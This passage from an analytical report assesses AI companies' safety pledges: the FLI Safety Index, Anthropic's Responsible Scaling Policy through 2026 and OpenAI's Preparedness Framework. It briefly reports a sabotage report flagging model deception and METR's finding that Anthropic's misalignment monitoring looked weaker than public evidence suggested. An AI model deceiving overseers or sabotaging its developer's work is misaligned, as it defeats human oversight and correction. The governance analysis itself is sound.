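Early signatories also did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. This largely repeats the finding about the Forum's members, because they are six of the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score gives no reason to think that signing early in itself made a difference.

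Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, so a high score may show only that a company promised what it was already doing. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they changed because of a pledge.

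### What a score measures

Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. For the other seven, a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. For example, nobody checked whether OpenAI's access controls work as OpenAI describes them. A company that had decoupled its policies from its work could score very well, because the checklist mostly counts published policies.

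A company's silence is stronger evidence of neglect for some commitments than for others. The zeros on weight security are weak evidence, because publishing how a company guards its weights could help a thief. The promise also covered only unreleased weights, and Meta and Stability AI release the weights of their main models.

Bug bounties, by contrast, only work if outsiders know about them, because they pay outsiders to report flaws. Wang and colleagues found no bounty clearly covering AI at eight companies, so most of those eight probably did not have one. Salesforce, for example, said it met this commitment through an existing bounty programme, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

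On the same commitment, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta got only half marks for doing what they had promised. The White House text let a company either set up a new bounty or add AI to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as separate items. Giving all five full marks raises the average from 34% to 50%.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on the watermarking commitment, their best result, but half of the sixteen make no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. Seven of Palantir's fourteen points come from defaults of this kind. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child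 sexual exploitation.

Companies can interpret vague commitments loosely when they report on their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met the second commitment, on sharing information, by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was already public, because Meta's interpretation would make the second commitment repeat the sixth. Their reading is better, but the White House had not defined information sharing. Anthropic, to its credit, published a page matching each of its commitments to what it had done, so that readers could check.

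The scores also reflect only what companies had done by the cut-off date. Google earned six of the seven points for public reporting, but a few months after the cut-off it was late with a model card.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a wider range of evidence, including press investigations, lawsuits, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire to the companies. Its reviewers judge whether a company's practices are good enough, regardless of what it promised, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had done what they promised.

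The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades. An A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for four of the six domains. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

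| | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F |
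| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F | F |

(Z.ai is the company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. The institute also prints OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, but 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

The three top-scoring companies all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. This isn't surprising, since publishing documents is easier than controlling superhuman AI, but it means that disclosure raises their overall grades here too.

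The reviewers were especially critical of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies that had weakened their pause pledges. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected to escape clauses tied to competitors' behaviour. If every company relies on such a clause, the least careful company sets the standard for all.

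In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that these offers would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop together on verifiable terms. None of the companies has defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company might make this offer whether it sincerely wanted a joint halt or expected never to have to honour the offer.

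The institute also concludes that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to practice. Much of the evidence concerns legislation. Reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public messages with Google's political conduct, and Musk's support for a California safety bill with xAI's silence on most policy questions. This is weaker evidence than a broken promise, because an executive can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. Hassabis also runs a laboratory inside Google and does not run the company's lobbying.

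### Objections to the Index

The institute is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute itself enlisted public figures as varied as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon for this call, according to Fortune (2025). Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire.

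These two indicators should not have been included, but they can't have changed the scores much. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, the pair would be worth at most about 0.14 of the 4.3 points. That could change a grade only near a boundary, as with xAI, whose score of 0.65 is just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. The grades also show little sign of favouritism towards donors. Musk was an early supporter of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and his company, xAI, received a failing grade.

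A more serious weakness is that the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with reasons, so others can find the mistakes in them.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Its customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need, and it considers it a risk in itself when a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one that rewards companies for stopping users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored higher. Mistral could also have published the safety framework it promised in Seoul while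 keeping its models open.

Chinese companies could also object that they have less reason to publish voluntary policies, because their government regulates them through binding rules and official standards. An index that gives credit for such policies will therefore score them lower. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to offset this, but did not tell them how much to adjust for the difference.

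Few companies have publicly addressed the substance of their grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the institute's previous edition, which covered eight companies. Afterwards, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Fortune that companies now take the Index more seriously, and mentioned Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. That openness is an improvement, though again one in disclosure. Participation has not grown steadily. Of the five American companies, all but Meta answered the questionnaire for the December 2025 edition. Meta did answer in 2026, but xAI no longer did.

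### Where the two assessments agree

Both assessments rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in almost the same order. OpenAI is narrowly ahead of Anthropic in one and behind it in the other, while Google is third and Meta fourth in both. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

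Wang and colleagues found little published evidence on whether companies protect their model weights, and the institute did not try to grade the subject because companies so rarely disclose anything about it. The public still could not tell whether most of the first signatories were protecting their weights three years after they promised to.

The four companies covered by both assessments each scored at least 67% on the White House pledges, and they are also the four that weakened their promises to pause. The groups overlap partly because a company can only weaken a promise it has made. But a company also gives up far less by running a bug bounty or publishing a model report than by pausing. A high score on the White House pledges is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep a safety promise that would delay a launch.

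## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a detailed promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026. The promise was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level up. The 2023 policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because Anthropic did not yet know what protection such models would need. Anthropic was therefore promising to pause unless it met standards it had not yet written.

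### The promise and its exception

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the September 2023 version, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic later described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

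The first version had a very narrow escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The clause's example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

Version 2, from October 2024, had a much wider clause. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Under the earlier clause, Larch, the invented company from earlier in this report, could relax its safeguards only if its rival Alder was about to cause a worldwide disaster. Version 2 would let Larch relax them if Alder was about to finish a similar model with weaker safeguards, which might happen in any month in a competitive industry.

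Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has argued that the policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair description of version 2, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 clause, which covered a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe, not a competitor with a weaker policy.

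### A narrower security standard, eight days before a launch

Anthropic first had to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. It hadn't shown that the model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer make a good case that the model wouldn't. It released the model with the safeguards on 22 May.

On 14 May, however, Anthropic had issued version 2.2 of the policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then the standard had covered theft of the model weights by Anthropic's employees. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, a category that included anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

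According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its main new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. Version 2.2 settled the disagreement by adopting the lower standard, which Anthropic could meet.

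An ambiguous standard needs clarifying, and Anthropic may have been right that protection against skilled insiders was not feasible that spring. But under the stricter interpretation, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it in breach of its own policy. Because Anthropic made the change eight days before the launch, outsiders can't separate the security argument for it from the commercial one. Anthropic moved the limit once, in writing, just before the limit would have applied, which doesn't look like the gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

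### Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

The next threshold concerned AI that does AI research. Anthropic worried that a model able to replace its researchers could speed up the development of its successors so much that no one could make them safe in time. Version 2 set the threshold at a model that could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

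By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. On 11 February it published a report on the danger that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it had known since Opus 4.5 that future models would come close to the threshold and had therefore promised such reports. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* reports that the company applied stricter scrutiny in advance instead of arguing about whether Opus 4.6 had formally crossed the threshold.

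Anthropic still judged, on thin evidence, that the model had not crossed the threshold. Models scored so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer separated dangerous models from merely capable ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

Still, the conclusion was probably right. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR examined Anthropic's much stronger internal models that autumn and found that human researchers were still in control and that AI mostly helped them as an assistant. If those models had not replaced Anthropic's researchers, Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have done so. But the method was weak, because a survey of insiders can't reassure anyone who suspects that insiders are biased.

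On 24 February, thirteen days after the sabotage report, Anthropic issued version 3.0 and abolished the threshold.

### What version 3.0 changed

The table follows Williams and Freund's comparison. RAND, a research institute, defines levels of security for model weights, and its Security Level 4 is meant to keep out state-backed thieves.

| | Until February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Promised, with an escape clause | Removed |
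| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels ahead, though ASL-4 was never clearly defined | Set out for the next capability level only |
| RAND Security Level 4 | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher threshold | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, and an affirmative case at the first | One higher threshold, and no promise of an affirmative case |
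| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Removed |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, without a formal threshold | Removed |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Compliance officer, anonymous reporting channel, yearly outside check on procedures | In force | Kept |
| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | Added |
| Risk Reports | None | Added, every three to six months |
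| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Added, as public goals that do not bind |
| Better safeguards at a competitor | No promise | Anthropic will try to match them at comparable cost |

A Risk Report is a public assessment of the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. In the report, Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with a model. If one reason is that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

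Version 3.0 changed Anthropic's commitments about future safeguards. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, though Anthropic had lowered ASL-3 security the year before. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it commits to a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if others do too or if it has a clear lead. If no competitor acts, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception publicly under the old policy, but it has to do nothing further under the new one.

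Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Williams and Freund count four versions before 3.0, so METR's list of nine implies four more since then. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the AI research threshold, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, the dates that reports cover, redactions, and how the company reviews the reports. Anthropic thus replaced its AI research threshold in February and changed the replacement within six months.

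In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company will move the line or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even when it technically isn't. In his view, companies should honour thresholds even when they think a crossing "should not count".

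### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) first credits the old policy with results. Anthropic built better classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers) because it had to meet ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish such documents, and Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

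It then gives three reasons for the change.

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
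- The higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's own experience supports the first reason well. The third is weaker than it looks, partly because the standard that Anthropic demoted to a recommendation was Security Level 4, while RAND's remark is about Level 5. Karnofsky does argue that no company could protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without slowing down drastically, but this is the situation for which Anthropic had promised to pause. A pause commitment only has an effect when safeguards aren't ready in time. The difficulty of the safeguards shows that the promise had become hard to keep. Anthropic needs a further argument to show that it was a bad promise, namely that a careful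 company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead and loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic could also have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy. It considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because outsiders would have had trouble noticing the loose definition.

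Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it, gives a more candid account. He says that slow regulation was nothing new and that the main motive was to correct a badly designed policy. In his view, the policy had worked when a goal was ambitious but achievable, as with the biology classifiers, where dozens of decisions across the company had to support the same aim. ASL-4 was different because staff could either attempt long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

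He also says the promise put Anthropic under an "enormous amount of pressure" when it judged whether safeguards were on track and whether a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for biological weapons or for dramatically faster AI research. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, its policy would require it to pause or slow down alone. That could be extremely damaging to the company and, he thought, would do the public little good. He still defends the calls Anthropic made, but wishes it had not been in that position.

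The record before version 3.0 partly supports his view. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure about the risk from biological weapons and applied ASL-3, the less convenient option. By its own account, though, the burden of doing so was reasonable. Anthropic had not yet had to choose between dismissing an unwelcome finding and halting for a long time, so its conduct was never fully tested under the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

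If a heavy penalty distorts a judgement, a company can remove the penalty, as Anthropic did, or have people who do not bear it make the judgement. Version 3.0 took only a small step towards the second remedy. It required outside review of a Risk Report only when the model was "highly capable", roughly meaning able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic had also significantly redacted the report.

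### People who had relied on the promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company.

Anthropic staff had encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He makes this point to show that good conduct spreads between companies competing for staff, but it also means that a researcher may have turned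 down another job partly because of a promise that no longer exists.

Karnofsky acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he says he always expected the first policy to be a draft, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits.

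That is reasonable for most of a safety policy, but not for a promise to stop. People value such a promise because it is supposed to hold even if the company changes its mind about the merits of stopping, including when it does so partly because of money. If Anthropic could reconsider whether a pause made sense once a pause became likely, the promise added little to its ordinary judgement.

Critics also asked why Anthropic hadn't waited until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky answers that the need might arrive quite soon, and that being seen to abandon the promise at the last moment would send a worse message than revising it on principle. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, and thinks other developers would have learned that they could scrap such commitments whenever they became inconvenient. This is one of his better arguments, though he accepts the drawback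 that Anthropic, having never invoked the clause, never had to say it was going ahead with a dangerous model because a competitor was.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They say Anthropic would have had three choices if its safeguards were not ready. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, because they think it is better to be honest than to retain commitments that a company won't follow.

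Williams and Freund still have serious complaints. They argue that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stops sends a costly and credible warning, and it will not get the same reaction by publishing a report in which it admits to high risk and justifies going ahead. Other companies might drop their own pauses without adopting the new reports, and three have already weakened their pause pledges, though not necessarily because of Anthropic. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for example a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should lobby for it harder than it has.

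They were less troubled than others partly because they had already doubted Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would stop or slow significantly because of such a policy. If he was right, the promise had been misleading for some time, and version 3.0 corrected the public's impression more than it changed what Anthropic would have done.

### Whether Risk Reports can replace the pause

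The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it found serious enough risks. Nothing in a Risk Report triggers a pause, so the report can protect the public only if it is accurate and someone acts on it. Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risks once admitting them no longer forced it to stop.

The early evidence partly bears this out. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised the risk of serious harm from its models' misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The admission was embarrassing because these classifiers were part of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic presents as the old policy's main success. The gap also means that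 Anthropic had partly failed to keep a promise it thought it was keeping.

Anthropic has let outsiders check its reports more often than version 3.0 required. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI research, then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

In October METR reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was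 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This matters because the policy is built on disclosure. A reader of the public report would have learned the right risk level but been too confident in the reasons for it. If the models had been more capable, the same reasoning might have led to the same reassuring risk level. Anthropic deserves credit for how it handled the criticism. It had the right to veto or redact the review and, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, removed nothing. The review was light, based only on the company's internal version of the report.

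METR had much deeper access for its next assessment. It spent eleven weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using unpublished data and interviews with staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup probably came from AI.

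In August Anthropic had reported that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that the August report understated the acceleration. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic was comparing its research with what it could do without AI, while METR was comparing recent progress with earlier progress. METR put the share of the speed-up due to AI at around 80%, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, and that was in October, with newer models. So "not yet twice as fast" may have been true in August. How close Anthropic was to its own threshold matters more. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from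 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic withheld more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted this evidence on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that a public account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap.

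The safety argument for the redactions is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI would increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the same redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so they do not show which consideration weighed more. They also show that transparency is limited as a replacement for a pause, because the case for hiding research grows stronger as the research becomes more dangerous.

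METR published its findings on 5 November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from the findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic relied on expectation, basing its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

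Under the old policy, this announcement could have triggered a pause. Version 3.0 set its AI research threshold at two years of ordinary progress compressed into one, which was how Anthropic had earlier defined the higher of its two AI research thresholds. Karnofsky named that higher threshold as one that would have obliged the company to stop or slow down unilaterally. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic had adjusted the threshold again by August, and the old policy's escape clause might have applied. But version 3.0 attached no pause to the threshold and committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

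Karnofsky could fairly point out that Anthropic declared the crossing less than nine months after removing the penalty for doing so, but the timing allows for other explanations. Anthropic made the declaration five days after an outside assessment that supported the same conclusion, and in a document where a misleading statement could bring lawsuits. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have said the same in an ordinary Risk Report, without METR's assessment or a share sale.

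### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay announcing several measures to slow the company down. Press reports differed on what the company was delaying. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also referred to a release in its headline, but the article described a delay to training.

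The six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

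Amodei also describes two separate delays but doesn't give the length of either. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay.

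The essay included two further measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic is also moving staff to safety and security work. Nolan reported that it had already reassigned dozens of technical employees indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

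Outsiders can't easily check the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that it delayed something, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. According to Tech Trenches, the company had already told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and had warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

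Anthropic chose the delay at least two weeks before it declared its threshold crossed, so that declaration was not the reason for the delay. No known rule in its policy required the delay.

The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But training delays don't reduce sales straight away, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic was also joining major share indexes that day and index funds had to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing. The cost should become visible in 2027, if a competitor releases a better model while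 Anthropic's is still in training.

Anthropic has held back before without a rule requiring it to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the company's failings, including version 3.0, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices it had made. One was holding back its Mythos model, which Amodei says lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

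The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice than it may appear, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every month or two. If each had advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would have covered between a quarter and a half of the time for which each was the newest, but Anthropic would have lost only the new model's advantage over the previous one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a significantly more powerful model in this way. He calls Anthropic's version an experiment, and Tech Trenches points out that the essay names nobody to check that the company keeps to the wait.

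The staff transfers may prove the most informative of these measures, because they take people away from work that makes money. They are also the easiest to verify. Anthropic has invited METR and two other organisations to work inside the company with "employee-like access", so the three organisations could count how many of the 100 or more staff have moved and how many are still in their new jobs a year later.

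Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. In 2023 the company had at least named the abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would need before going further. In January it will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training again.

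## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in use

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI still had a written instruction to halt development. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, as it records in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). In April 2025 it replaced that framework with the version that applied when the events of 2026 began.

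### Two levels of danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
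| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

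OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so for all three categories it must "halt further development" until it has. This commitment to pause applies only at the Critical level.

The framework may also take effect late. One sign that a model is Critical for self-improvement is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time OpenAI needed in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps this up "for several months". At that rate, OpenAI could produce three generations in the first three months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months". It proposes a halt once models can complete half of the tasks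 that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. OpenAI has an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that is hard to measure too.

The 2025 revision also narrowed the list of dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, on the grounds that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, found this unconvincing, because the old Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. In a decision that became important in 2026, OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy from a wider tracked category to a list of subjects for further research.

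### Who decides

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.

The group cannot block a launch. OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and under the framework it has no power to "filibuster". They also appoint its members and can renew their one-year terms. NASA's safety staff similarly depended on the activities they oversaw. Only OpenAI's directors can overrule the chief executive, and their safety committee can review and reverse decisions.

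In 2025, OpenAI also added an escape clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

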